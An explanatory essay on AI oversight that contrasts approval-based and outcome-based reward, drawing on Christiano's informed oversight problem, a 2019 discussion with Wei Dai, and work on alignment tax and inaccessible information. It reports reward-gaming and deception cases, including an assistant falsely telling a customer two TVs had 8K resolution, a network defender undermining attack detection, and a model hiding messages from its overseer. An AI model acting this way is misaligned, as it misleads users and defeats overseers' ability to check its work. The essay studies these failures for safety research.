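# When an AI Model Can Foresee Good Outcomes That Its Overseer Cannot Verify

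## Judging an action before and after its results

Developers train many AI systems by reward. A person or a program judges what the system does, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This judging is a long-standing problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make such systems do what people want. A system that has learned from enough records of past actions and their results may predict which new actions will go well, even when its judge cannot see why. If the judge rewards only actions that look good in advance, those predictions go unused, but rewarding results may produce a system that fakes good results.

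A model here is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The overseer is the person, team or AI-assisted system that judges the model's actions, and the reward is that judgement expressed as a number. Writers often say that a reward gives the model an "incentive", which can simply mean that training pushes its behaviour in a certain direction, without implying that the model wants anything.

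Models can also learn without any reward, by imitating examples of what people wrote or did. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things, receives a reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Many systems use both. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. Imitation alone tends to keep a model near the level of its examples, while reinforcement learning can keep improving it as long as the reward distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. AlphaProof had an unusually good reward because a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, and nothing comparable exists for business advice or public policy.

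### Approval reward and outcome reward

Suppose an employee proposes moving a product launch from spring to autumn. The manager could read the proposal, ask questions, judge how the move is likely to go, and set the employee's bonus that afternoon. Or she could let the launch go ahead, wait a year, and set the bonus according to sales. The first bonus corresponds to an approval reward, which the overseer bases on how good they expect an action to be, without seeing its later results. The second corresponds to an outcome reward, which depends on results observed after the action.

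*The spectrum* (2022) draws the same contrast for an AI system that advises a company on trades, product launches and hiring. It comes from Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning. In what Ought calls outcome-based training, the developer trains the adviser on business returns, so that it favours actions that look good in hindsight. In process-based training, the developer trains it to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, and gives the supervisor AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. For process-based training, Ought also wants the system to consist of steps that a human can understand one by one.

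Silver and Sutton call judging an action by its results a "grounded reward" and judging it beforehand "human prejudgement". Their examples show that the difference is timing and has little to do with whether a human does the judging. An expert who reads a cake recipe and rates it is prejudging, while a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, because the report measures a consequence of the recipe.

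They favour judging an action by its results. They think judging it beforehand usually puts a strict limit on performance, since the model cannot discover strategies that the human rater underappreciates. Ought favours judging beforehand, for two reasons. First, results are often unavailable. Nobody can wait thirty years to learn the long-term consequences of a vaccine before rewarding the forecast. Second, a sufficiently capable system trained on a measure of results will find ways to raise the measure that are unrelated to what it stood for, such as compromising the sensors that feed it. One might add that a single result is weak evidence about a decision, since the autumn launch may do well because a competitor went bankrupt in August.

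To address the worry about gaming, Silver and Sutton would let the user's feedback adjust which signals count towards the reward, so that the system can correct a badly chosen measure as it goes along. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes strenuously disagrees with their view that the safety problem is straightforward and that they already know in outline how to solve it.

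A model can also game approval, because its action can influence the judge. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with small language models trained as advisers, mainly shopping assistants. The assistant could see a table of prices and features for three products, but the simulated customer had to ask about them. Customers scored 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that failed their requirement. If they bought a suitable product, they scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. When the reward came from ratings at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the customers' score fell below zero. One assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

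The definitions in *RLHS* locate the fault quite precisely. Write *U*(*s*) for the benefit the customer can expect if the true state of the world is *s*. The two ways of judging the conversation are then

- foresight value: the average of *U*(*s*), with *s* drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation;
- hindsight value: the average of *U*(*s*), with *s* drawn from a separate model of the world that has not seen the conversation.

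The assistant's words can raise the foresight value by changing the customer's beliefs, without doing the customer any good, but they cannot influence the separate world model in this way. When Liang and colleagues showed the rater a simulated result of the purchase before asking for a rating, the real score rose through training and ended above zero. In most of these experiments another language model played both the customer and the rater, though the hindsight method also did better in an online study with human participants. The customer did not know what was in the table, and an overseer who could check the features would not have been misled about the televisions. The experiment is therefore best read as a case of approval from someone badly informed.

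The comparison with a manager also has a limit, which Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). Some versions of approval training reward each step separately, and later events don't affect the reward. Even an employee who doesn't care about the company knows that he will meet his boss next week and that the recipient of his email may reply. This kind of training gives a model no reason to consider either. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine writing each email in the belief that the world will end just before it is sent, and that the boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right. Any concern the model's behaviour shows for the project's future has to come from the boss's expectations.

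In practice, a reward can combine the two kinds. For example, an overseer might watch the first week of a project and then estimate the rest. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which presents a step-by-step method, rules out any approval that depends on observing what the action led to. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a range of intermediate rewards, in which the safety benefit shrinks as approval depends more on observed results, until the method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

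### What it means to verify an action

"The overseer cannot verify that this action is good" can mean several things, and people who argue about it do not always have the same meaning in mind.

Saying that an overseer cannot verify an outcome can mean that she cannot follow the reasons for expecting it in advance. A manager who can follow them looks at the case for an autumn launch, checks when retailers restock, and comes to expect a good result on her own grounds, even if she can't write those grounds down. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier Webb telescopes to go by, but they expected this one to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it well.

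Being unable to verify can also mean that the manager cannot observe the result, because it is too far off, it costs too much to measure, or someone has tampered with the measurement. It can also mean that she has no track record to rely on. If the employee has predicted the last twenty launch dates and got seventeen right, the manager may reasonably trust the next prediction without understanding it.

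A well-known move in the board game Go shows how judgments of an action can differ before and after its results. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and strong players took it for a blunder. They understood that it was brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues use it as an example of an action whose value no human overseer could have predicted. But anyone could see who won AlphaGo's games, so a spectator who knew how often it won would have had fair grounds for trusting the move while it still looked like a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues note that Go is an easy case because its rules define winning exactly. Where the reward may be wrong, a baffling move could be a discovery or an exploit, and humans cannot count on being able to tell which.

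The dispute between Paul Christiano and his critics is mainly about judging an action in advance by following the reasons for it. Observed results and track records are partial substitutes, which let an overseer reward a good action without understanding it. An observed result covers only what someone observed. Sales can rise, for example, because the employee quietly offered discounts that will hurt the business next year. A track record is a collection of such results, so it omits whatever the observers missed, and it is most informative about cases that resemble the ones in it.

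People can combine the two methods. Ought describes a business adviser for which humans pick out several actions that look about equally good in foresight, and a predictor whose workings nobody can inspect chooses among them by forecasting their long-term results. The shortlist rests on the overseer's understanding, while trust in the final choice depends on the predictor's record. The predictor cannot choose an excellent action that the humans left off the list. The simulated purchases in *RLHS* also mix the methods, because the rater judges a result that a model produced. The rating is therefore only as accurate as the model's predictions.

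### Competitiveness and safety cost

If the manager pays only for proposals she can follow, and a rival firm pays for sales, the rival may get more out of its employees. Researchers ask whether safe training methods put developers at a similar disadvantage. Competitiveness is how close a safely trained system comes, in ability and cost, to one trained without the safety measure. The alignment tax, as most of the literature calls it, is the performance, money or time that the developer gives up for the measure. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Byrnes compares two teams. The head of Team A insists on approval training, while the head of Team B lets the staff build the most powerful system they can. The alignment tax is however much more powerful Team B's system turns out to be.

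*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates the cost of training from the quality of the product. A method has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Approval reward can fall short on either. An overseer that costs ten times as much to run as the model and judges every tenth action roughly doubles the cost of running the model in training. A system that learns only what its overseer can foresee may be cheap to train but still lose to its competitors on the market. To some extent, a developer can trade training cost against performance, since longer and better-informed reviews make training more expensive but improve the product.

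Timing can matter independently of quality and price. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, imagines a race in which the first very capable system gains control of events. A project loses this race if its system arrives a hundred days late, even if that system is twice as good at half the price.

Some of these costs can be measured. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* to measure lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If a safer model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better attempt to match a less safe one, it carries a 100% tax. Leike roughly guessed that the alignment work for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. The performance tax can also be negative. On prompts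 from OpenAI's users, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But overseers could judge those answers fairly easily, so the result is weak evidence about actions whose merits they cannot see.

Researchers want safe methods to be competitive because they expect developers to drop the ones that are not. Leike thought that even a 10% loss in performance might stop developers from adopting a safe method in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers and nobody enforces a common safety standard. Hubinger makes a related point about doing nothing, which cannot itself cause a catastrophe but leaves the world as it would have been anyway. A safe system has to be good enough to change something, for instance by helping with further safety research.

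How much performance loss is acceptable depends on the use. Leike argued that AI systems working on alignment research do not have to win customers, so a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable there. If the research would otherwise cost 1% of the budget for a new AI system, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. Developers also do not have to treat market conditions as fixed. The Alignment Forum's page *Alignment Tax* credits Christiano with the idea that companies and governments can become willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. His work on overseers aims to reduce it.

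### Amplification

Christiano first stated the problem while working on amplification, a scheme for making the overseer stronger as the model improves. In its basic operation, which Hubinger writes as Amp(*M*), a human answers a question with access to a model *M*, and can split the question into parts and put them to copies of the model. The developer then trains *M* to imitate the answers of this combined system, or to earn its approval, and the improved *M* becomes the human's assistant for the next round. If the combined overseer always knows at least what the model knows, approval reward sacrifices very little, because the overseer can foresee any good result that the model can. This depends on whether splitting up questions gives the overseer access to everything the model has learned.

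## Why an overseer's approval wastes what the model can foresee

In December 2014, Paul Christiano, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, described what he called approval-directed behaviour. He imagined a human, Hugh, overseeing an AI system, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed system instead picks the action it expects to bring about some state of the world, whatever anyone thinks of the action itself.

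Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much better one action is than another. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It estimates a 1% chance of a collapse, and it thinks Hugh knows for sure whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, staying put 0.995 and falling into the river 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put is rated higher, so Arthur stays.

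Even with well-graded ratings, Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits how good the decision can be. Christiano's example was chess, where Arthur should play moves that are actually good, but approval favours moves that Hugh thinks are good. If Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that wins in fifteen moves and Hugh takes it for a blunder, Arthur plays something else.

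Christiano accepted this limitation in 2014 because he expected such a system to fail gracefully. If Hugh, the overseer, is too apathetic to look closely at proposals, Arthur, the agent, makes little effort and somebody soon notices. By contrast, a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from the people who could correct it. If Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, some of that ability is wasted. Christiano considered this a serious problem but thought trial and error could fix it, and he expected developers to strengthen the overseer and the agent in parallel.

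He put the choice more starkly in an October 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. If they refuse every time, they permanently give up many things the AI could do for them.

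Refusing would be much easier if nobody else were building AI. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, because careful developers can't go slowly while others hurry. He then qualified this, saying that most people want nicer things next year whether or not they have rivals, so perhaps a third of the problem would remain without competition.

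### What the overseer would have to know

By 2016 Christiano was calling this the informed oversight problem. In his example, a developer wants a model to paint original pictures, but an overseer who sees only the finished picture can't distinguish an original from a close copy of something she has never seen. She could check which pictures the model consulted while it worked, but she has no such list if it memorised them during training. A plagiarised picture may then receive a high reward, even though the process that produced it contained the information needed to show it was copied.

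Informed oversight means that the overseer can find out everything the model knows about how good a proposed action is. The page *Informed oversight* on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, gives a formal version. An overseer *B* with utility function *U* gives an agent *A* a reward *B*(*y*) for an output *y*. From *A*'s position, maximising *B*(*y*) amounts to maximising *U*(*y*) if *B*(*y*) is an efficient estimate of *U*(*y*) relative to *A*, which roughly means that *A* cannot predict in which direction the estimate is wrong. *B* can be more intelligent than *A* and still fail this test, because *A* may have had thoughts while producing *y* that *B* never had.

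Christiano stated a similar standard in his writing on reward design. No reward will capture human preferences perfectly, but one may be good enough if the model cannot predict where it falls short. When two outcomes have the same expected reward, the model should be unable to predict which one people would prefer. If it can predict this, the reward leaves out something the model can foresee, which might be a benefit the model has no incentive to pursue or a harm it has no incentive to avoid.

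In 2019, commenters tested the argument in a long exchange under a republished version of that essay. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had followed Christiano's work closely, asked most of the questions. Dai had earlier worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, only because Christiano's had received less scrutiny.

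In the exchange with Dai, Christiano was arguing both that a cautious overseer makes the system uncompetitive and that the obvious way to make it competitive is unsafe. Dai couldn't see the danger because he had assumed that the overseer, like Hugh, rewards only actions whose good consequences he can anticipate. Christiano eventually separated the two claims. If a model trained on historical data could predict good consequences that the overseer can't, the developer sacrifices competitiveness, because nothing motivates the model to use its understanding for the developer's benefit.

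### Rating unexplained actions low

Dai suggested that an overseer who cannot see the reason for an action could give it a low rating. This would limit the model to the overseer's level, but amplification could raise that level later.

Christiano gave the example of an action X that leads to good results in practice, for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who follows Dai's rule can never reward X. Christiano thought it plausible that humans rely heavily on regularities of this kind to act intelligently. Medicine has many examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. An overseer following the rule also could not have rewarded AlphaGo's move 37.

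It is also unclear how the overseer should apply the rule. Almost any action has many consequences she understands and many she doesn't, so she cannot sort actions by whether she understands their consequences. Nor can she rule out consequences she hasn't thought of. She can penalise an action for a hidden flaw only if she has some sign of it.

Dai then proposed that the overseer ask herself how much she would approve of the action if she had come up with it. She would sometimes approve of actions with bad consequences she hadn't foreseen, but she makes that mistake with her own ideas too. Christiano thought the cases differ because people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search. He thought powerful searches were scary for the same reason.

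A manager's approval is less reliable when a model has searched for plans she will like, because the search also favours bad plans that she mistakes for good ones. Suppose one plan in a thousand is a disaster that looks excellent to her. If she thinks up ten plans herself, probably none of them will be such a disaster. If a model searches a million plans for the one she will like best, about a thousand will be disasters of this kind, and the search may well rank one of them first, even though her judgement is as good as before.

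Another participant described an agent that searches for plans that serve a malicious aim but look good to the overseer and have an ordinary explanation. Giving confusing actions low ratings would not stop this agent, because its plans aren't confusing. Dai replied that further training should gradually remove the malicious aim, because a similar agent that cared slightly more about looking good and slightly less about that aim would earn more reward. The other participant agreed in theory, but pointed out that reinforcement learning in practice is not guaranteed to find the best possible agent.

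They compared the situation to lobbying and espionage. Dai thought the comparison unfair because a lobbyist has facts and time that the politician lacks, whereas in amplification the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The other participant conceded that this left the outcome uncertain. The worry was more that nobody had a good argument for expecting things to go well than that anyone could show they would go badly.

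### Asking for an explanation

Dai also asked why the model couldn't explain its proposals, so that the overseer could use the explanations as hints. Christiano had two objections. First, the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and a model rewarded for approved actions has little incentive to give one. A second system could be trained to give it, which leads to debate, but whether debate works is a separate question. Second, a model can learn things from complicated regularities in its training data, and hints may not be enough to show those regularities to anyone else. He later called such knowledge inaccessible information.

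In one of Arbital's examples of when an explanation helps, a model has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid in a way that is consistent with some full solution. The overseer can solve Sudokus herself, but her solutions usually don't match the model's fragment, so she can't tell whether the fragment is part of a full solution. The model can easily fix this by showing her its full solution, which she can check.

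Suppose an overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. A model that has hidden a message could prove it by revealing how to decode it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains no message. If the overseer cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart, she has to give them all the same score, so she either rewards hidden messages or fails to reward clean pictures.

Arbital restates both cases with a one-way function *O*, such as SHA-256, which is quick to compute but very hard to reverse. If the overseer wants a string of the form *O*(111*x*), the model can reveal *x* and she can compute *O*(111*x*) to check. If she wants a string that is *not* of that form for any short *x*, a dishonest model can pick *x* at random and submit *O*(111*x*), which looks to her like any other random string. She could demand that the model generate its string by a provably random procedure,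 but that wouldn't work for problems much different from this one.

A comment on the page explains how the Sudoku and cat cases differ. In the Sudoku case, the agent can justify its answer, so it is easy to give it an incentive to do that. In the cat case, only the bad answer has a short proof, and someone needs an incentive to produce it. Realistic decisions will have many arguments on both sides, so the overseer must find a way to elicit the negative ones.

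Christiano had considered rewarding the model for explaining its actions. The model would choose an action and an explanation together, and its reward would be the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, the alignment researcher William Saunders points out that a good explanation can lower the evaluation, for instance by revealing a flaw. The two parts of the reward then conflict, and both also affect which actions the model takes.

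Suppose a simple action scores 8 on evaluation, and its explanation adds only 1 because there is little to explain. A needlessly intricate action scores 6, but its explanation adds 4. The totals are 9 and 10, so training favours the intricate action. The comment on Arbital's page likewise criticises this reward for producing actions optimised to be rich in information.

### Showing the overseer the training data

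Dai wondered next whether the overseer's problem was that she lacked memory. The model learns from all its past training data and from each new judgement, while the overseer starts with the same fixed knowledge each time. If memory is the problem, one could give her access to the data.

Christiano agreed that the data might help, and thought it was one reason informed oversight isn't obviously impossible. But a model and an overseer can learn different amounts from the same data. Developers train models by gradient descent, which makes a vast number of small adjustments to the model's parameters, each in the direction that would have improved its results. The overseer's explicit method of looking for patterns might miss some of what the model learned this way.

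In a related discussion of how much the overseer has to understand, Dai asked whether informed oversight amounts to reverse engineering the model, which would make amplification a very constrained way of writing programs by hand. Such a method could hardly compete with ordinary machine learning, whose advantage is that nobody has to write the program. Christiano replied that the overseer has to understand what facts the model "knows", not everything it does. For example, linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably "knows" nothing that its user doesn't, yet running a regression is much easier than working out a good line by hand.

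The size of the loss depends on what kind of knowledge the model has learned. If a model predicts house prices from floor area and distance to the station, an overseer can learn those facts and lose very little. Christiano's problem arises when the model's predictions depend on many weak patterns that nobody can list.

### "Things like this have worked before"

An overseer can sometimes approve X without such a list, because she can see from the record that actions like X have turned out well. Dai made this point early on, saying that by "understand" he meant only that the overseer can see that an action is good, even if she can't say why. The model could simply tell her that X works and that she can check for herself.

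Christiano conceded that overseers reason like this and that such reasoning is too important to leave out. An overseer who refuses to use it gives up competitiveness. But if she uses it, the danger of rewarding results returns, even when she never looks at the results of the action she is judging. An action may have "worked" only in the sense that its results looked good, and the model may have evidence of this that she lacks.

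Dai pointed out that the same thing can happen to someone who isn't using AI. In his example, he protects his own network with an imperfect attack detector. He tries several measures, and one happens to make the detector miss an attack. The measure seems to have worked, so he does a lot more of it. This example is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier claim that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work. If they sometimes rely on what worked before, they don't always understand why their decisions work.

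The objection seems right, and it suggests that human and AI decisions differ only in degree. A person trying ten security measures will rarely find one that fools the detector. Training tries an enormous number of variations and reinforces the ones that score well, so if a misleading measure exists, training will find it much more often.

In the related discussion, Christiano described when a track record is enough. His example was the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating theorems without proofs. Suppose Ramanujan has an intuition that a theorem is true, and others have learned to trust such intuitions by checking them against proofs. They may rely on the intuition "because it works", but they need to know more when it also supports claims they can't check.

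Some elementary probability shows why more data may not help there. Compare two hypotheses about a source of advice:

- H₁: its statements are always true;
- H₂: its statements are true exactly where someone can check them.

After *n* successful checks, the odds between the hypotheses are

P(H₁ | data) / P(H₂ | data) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)].

Both hypotheses predict every check perfectly, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Correct launch dates do not favour H₁ over H₂, whether there are twenty or twenty thousand of them. Any preference for H₁ has to come from the prior, for instance because H₁ is simpler.

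Dai worried that H₂ might end up with a probability of almost 50%, far too high for a scheme that relies on such judgements repeatedly. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He added that H₂ is probably not catastrophic in itself, since a source that is unreliable on uncheckable questions may just make ordinary mistakes. It becomes catastrophic if the source is optimising for something, for example if it tells the truth to earn trust that it will later exploit. The overseer can't detect this from a record of checked statements and would have to know what is going on inside the source.

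### Waiting for amplification to catch up

Christiano's own research programme seemed to offer a solution. If the overseer can't see today why X is good, the next round of amplification might let her see it, and the model could start using X then. The model's knowledge would go unused for a while, but it would not be permanently wasted.

Christiano thought the amplified overseer might keep lagging behind the model. If the reasoning behind X is complicated, the overseer may not follow it until the model has become much more capable. By then the model will have learned of more sophisticated actions, Y, whose merits only a still more capable system could work out. The overseer may eventually understand each action, but at any given moment there are some whose benefits the model can foresee and the overseer cannot. A rival who rewards results can use Y straight away.

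The size of this lag is an empirical question that the argument does not settle. Few developers would abandon a safer method because the overseer is usually a week behind, but most probably would if she were several years behind in a market where models improve every few months.

Dai was also puzzled that Christiano now seemed to want an agent that knew more than its overseer, since earlier accounts had described each round of training as turning the amplified overseer into a faster but less capable agent. Christiano answered that he didn't want this, and that informed oversight is the step that would ensure the overseer is more capable, in the strong sense of knowing everything the agent knows. Help from several copies of an assistant can easily make a person better at most questions without meeting this condition, because the agent may have picked up some detail that none of the copies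 brings to her attention.

### Imitation instead of reinforcement

If amplification did produce an overseer like that, Dai saw no reason to use reinforcement learning. He listed the usual reasons for preferring it to imitation: nobody can demonstrate the task, judging attempts takes less effort than demonstrating, or the developer wants the model to surpass its demonstrators. None of these seemed to apply, because an amplified overseer could demonstrate the task at the level the developer wants.

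Christiano again cited competitiveness. He didn't see how a system trained only by imitation could compete, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. Another participant argued that finding an action the overseer approves of may take much less computing power than reproducing how she would have chosen one. The training of AlphaProof suggests that reinforcement learning adds a lot in mathematics, where a proof checker grades every attempt, but it is weaker evidence about tasks whose results are hard to judge.

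Training a model only by imitation would remove part of the problem. Researchers distinguish outer alignment, whether the training signal specifies the right goal, from inner alignment, whether the trained model pursues that goal. Christiano thought that developers who used only imitation would not need informed oversight for outer alignment, but would still need it for inner alignment, to detect a model that had learned to reason towards some other end. Hubinger, who discussed the same essay with Dai, was more sceptical than Christiano of going beyond imitation. Dai said he would be a lot more optimistic if developers trained the model's answers by imitation and used reinforcement learning only to make it transparent.

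Dai also asked about the resources needed to run the overseer. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown could be small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning, and he hoped that a model could learn from many attempts while the overseer judged only a few. One commenter doubted that a few judgements are enough to determine what the overseer wants. Dai worried that a resource-intensive overseer would be harder for the model to predict. A model can predict a simple reward accurately and test many candidate actions against its predictions. With an overseer that is harder to predict, it would test fewer candidates and might choose worse ones. The system could then be less competitive than one trained on a simple reward, even if the overseer knew everything that the model knows.

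### Rewarding results

A developer who finds these losses too great can reward the model for what actually happens. The overseer then doesn't have to predict that X will go well, because she will see the result afterwards, and the model is rewarded for using what it has learned.

Christiano illustrates the problem with a system that defends a computer network. Its owner gives it a high reward when there seems to have been no attack, so training favours actions that lead the owner to conclude there was none. The system can achieve this by stopping attackers or by undermining the mechanisms that would have detected them. If undermining detection is easier or more reliable, outcome reward favours it.

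The same reasoning applies to a system whose job is to make its owner rich. It can acquire resources, or convince the owner that he has a lot when he has hardly any. The foresight that made the system useful also makes it better at the deception, because predicting which actions will satisfy the owner takes a good model of the world.

Watching the system closely may not help much. An overseer of the network defender could see every bit that crosses an interface and learn almost nothing, because harmless and disastrous sequences can look alike to someone who doesn't know what the bits do. Christiano concluded that an overseer who wants to discourage trouble must be able to detect any trouble the agent deliberately causes, which again requires knowing what the agent knows.

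Dai warned that training could teach an agent to exploit a flaw in its evaluation without the agent intending to. A line of thought about an unrelated topic might happen to trigger the flaw and score well, and training would then reinforce that line of thought. An overseer who inspected the agent's reasoning for signs of a plot would find none. Hubinger replied that training changes a model slowly and continuously, so an amplified earlier version should be able to catch such a flaw as it develops. Dai wasn't so sure that future methods would be slow and continuous, since people sometimes see where a process is heading and jump directly to the end.

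Approval reward has this danger too, since an overseer's judgement in advance can be flawed. Under outcome reward, the system can also interfere with the results themselves, and it has a reason to.

### Putting numbers on the dilemma

The value of information, a standard quantity in decision theory, gives a way to measure what approval reward wastes. Let *U* be the true value of what happens, *a* an action, and *I* the information available to whoever chooses. The best that a chooser with information *I* can achieve on average is

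V(I) = E[ max over *a* of E(U | *a*, I) ].

The inner expectation is the chooser's estimate of each action given what they know in the case at hand. The chooser takes the action with the highest estimate, and the outer expectation averages over all the cases that might come up. The loss from approval reward is then

Loss = V(I_model) − V(I_overseer).

If the model knows everything relevant that the overseer knows and more, the loss from approval training cannot be negative, because the model could ignore its extra knowledge and choose what the overseer would have chosen. The loss is zero when the extra knowledge, however much there is, would never change the best choice.

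In an invented case, a model chooses between two actions. Action A is safe and always worth 10. Action X is worth 100 in 30% of cases and −50 in the other 70%, and only the model can tell which kind it faces.

The overseer values X at 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−50) = −5, so she prefers A every time and gets 10. Someone with the model's knowledge would take X in the good cases and A in the rest, for an average of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. The overseer loses 27 without making a mistake, since A is the best choice for someone who can't tell the cases apart.

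Partial understanding recovers part of the loss. If amplification lets the overseer recognise a share *r* of the good cases, and she never mistakes a bad case for a good one, she gets 10 + 27*r*. Informed oversight would achieve *r* = 1, at which point approval reward causes no loss.

Now let some failures look like successes. In a share *q* of all cases, which come out of the bad 70%, X appears to yield 100 but is really worth −400. Outcome reward cannot distinguish these from the good cases, so it teaches the model to take X in both. The model takes A in the remaining 0.7 − *q* of cases. The true average is

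0.3 × 100 − 400*q* + 10 × (0.7 − *q*) = 37 − 410*q*,

while the average that the developer observes is

0.3 × 100 + 100*q* + 10 × (0.7 − *q*) = 37 + 90*q*.

| Share of disguised failures (*q*) | True value, approval reward | True value, outcome reward | Value the developer observes under outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 37 | 37 |
| 2% | 10 | 28.8 | 38.8 |
| 5% | 10 | 16.5 | 41.5 |
| 10% | 10 | −4 | 46 |

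Outcome reward does worse than the overseer's cautious choice when *q* exceeds 27/410, or about 6.6%. The last column is probably more worrying, because the observed results improve as the true results get worse. A developer comparing the two methods by measured performance would choose outcome reward in every row.

Trials don't solve this. At *q* = 10%, the model chooses X in 40% of cases, and a quarter of those are disguised failures. Every case where it chooses X is recorded as a success worth 100, although the true average for these cases is −25. An overseer who approves X because the model's recommendations have always worked will get the same −4 overall as outcome reward.

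The threshold depends heavily on how bad a disguised failure is. It equals the gain from using the model's knowledge, 27, divided by the loss from being fooled once, which is the 10 given up by not taking A plus the damage done by X. If a disguised failure is worth −50, like an ordinary one, outcome reward remains the better choice until *q* reaches 45%. If it is worth −4,000, the threshold falls to about 0.7%, or roughly one case in 150. Someone running a power plant might fairly choose outcome reward, since the main ways to fake success, such as buying in electricity or tampering with the meters, are easy to check for, but someone guarding a network that holds state secrets might not.

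A better-informed overseer lowers the threshold too. If she recognises two thirds of the good cases, approval reward yields 28, and outcome reward beats it only if *q* is below about 2.2%.

The example treats *q* as fixed, which favors outcome reward. Christiano's network defender searches for actions that will look successful, so a more capable system may find disguised failures where a weaker one would find none. Greater capability may also raise the 27, because a better model can foresee more good actions that its overseer would reject.

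## Why asking the model does not bring its knowledge out

In the 2019 exchange, Christiano doubted that an overseer could learn everything a model knows by asking it to explain its proposals. A year later he traced the difficulty to training. A developer can train a model to answer questions, but she can correct only the answers that someone can check. A model that learns to get those right may still give false answers to the rest.

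### Accessible and inaccessible information

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. The developer can check each prediction against what Alice actually says. To predict her well, the model may have built a detailed representation of what she is thinking, and in that sense it "knows" her thoughts. But the developer has nothing to check this representation against, and the model doesn't put it into words.

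In Christiano's definition, *accessible* information is the smallest set closed under two mechanisms:

- direct checking: if the developer can check X, using other accessible information, then X is accessible;
- transfer: if the simplest model that provides some accessible information X also provides Y, then Y is accessible.

The set starts with what the developer can check directly and grows by adding whatever either mechanism then yields, until neither yields anything new. Anything still outside the set is inaccessible.

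Whether something can be checked is a matter of degree, and for simplicity Christiano counts anything as checkable if someone can test it even once during training. Experiments extend what can be checked a little, since the developer can find out what Alice would say in a situation, but only if the developer can set that situation up. Christiano gives many other examples of things that are easy to check alongside related things that are harder. A man can read his bank statement, but it is harder to check how much money he really has. He can see what is on his screen without knowing whether someone has broken into the computer, and he can tell whether an argument convinces him without knowing whether it is correct.

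Better instruments can make more information accessible. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of Neptune in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope and corrected their calculation by one degree. But new instruments will probably never cover every fact that people care about.

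A model trained to predict the next minute, hour or day might also predict the next month or year, but Christiano found this kind of transfer dicey and didn't know whether long-range predictions are accessible. The transfer would work if the simplest way to predict a day ahead were a perfect physical simulation, because the developer could just run the simulation for longer. A developer can test one-year forecasts by training the model on data up to some past date and checking its forecasts against the year that followed, but she can't do this for the thirty-year effects of something invented last spring.

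He thought transfer was much less likely for Alice's thoughts. Even if the model represents them in detail, it needs extra machinery to turn that representation into a description people can understand. Predicting what she says may require almost all the work of finding out what she thinks, but not this last step.

Scientific theories have the same structure. For example, physicists inferred the electron from the behaviour of larger objects. Christiano wasn't worried about theories, because they are usually very simple. He worried more about intuitions that nobody can fully explain, such as a programmer's sense that some code will be hard to maintain.

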